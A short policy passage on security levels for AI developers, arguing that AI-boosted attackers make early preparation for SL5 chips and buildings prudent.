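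The main objection is that attackers in a given class become more capable. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national security programme by Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. Thiergart gave an early example from 2025, when someone used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. A developer that plans for today's criminals may therefore face much more capable ones before its next data centre opens.

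To address this problem, Thiergart and colleagues want developers to order suitable chips and buildings now, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding they need it.
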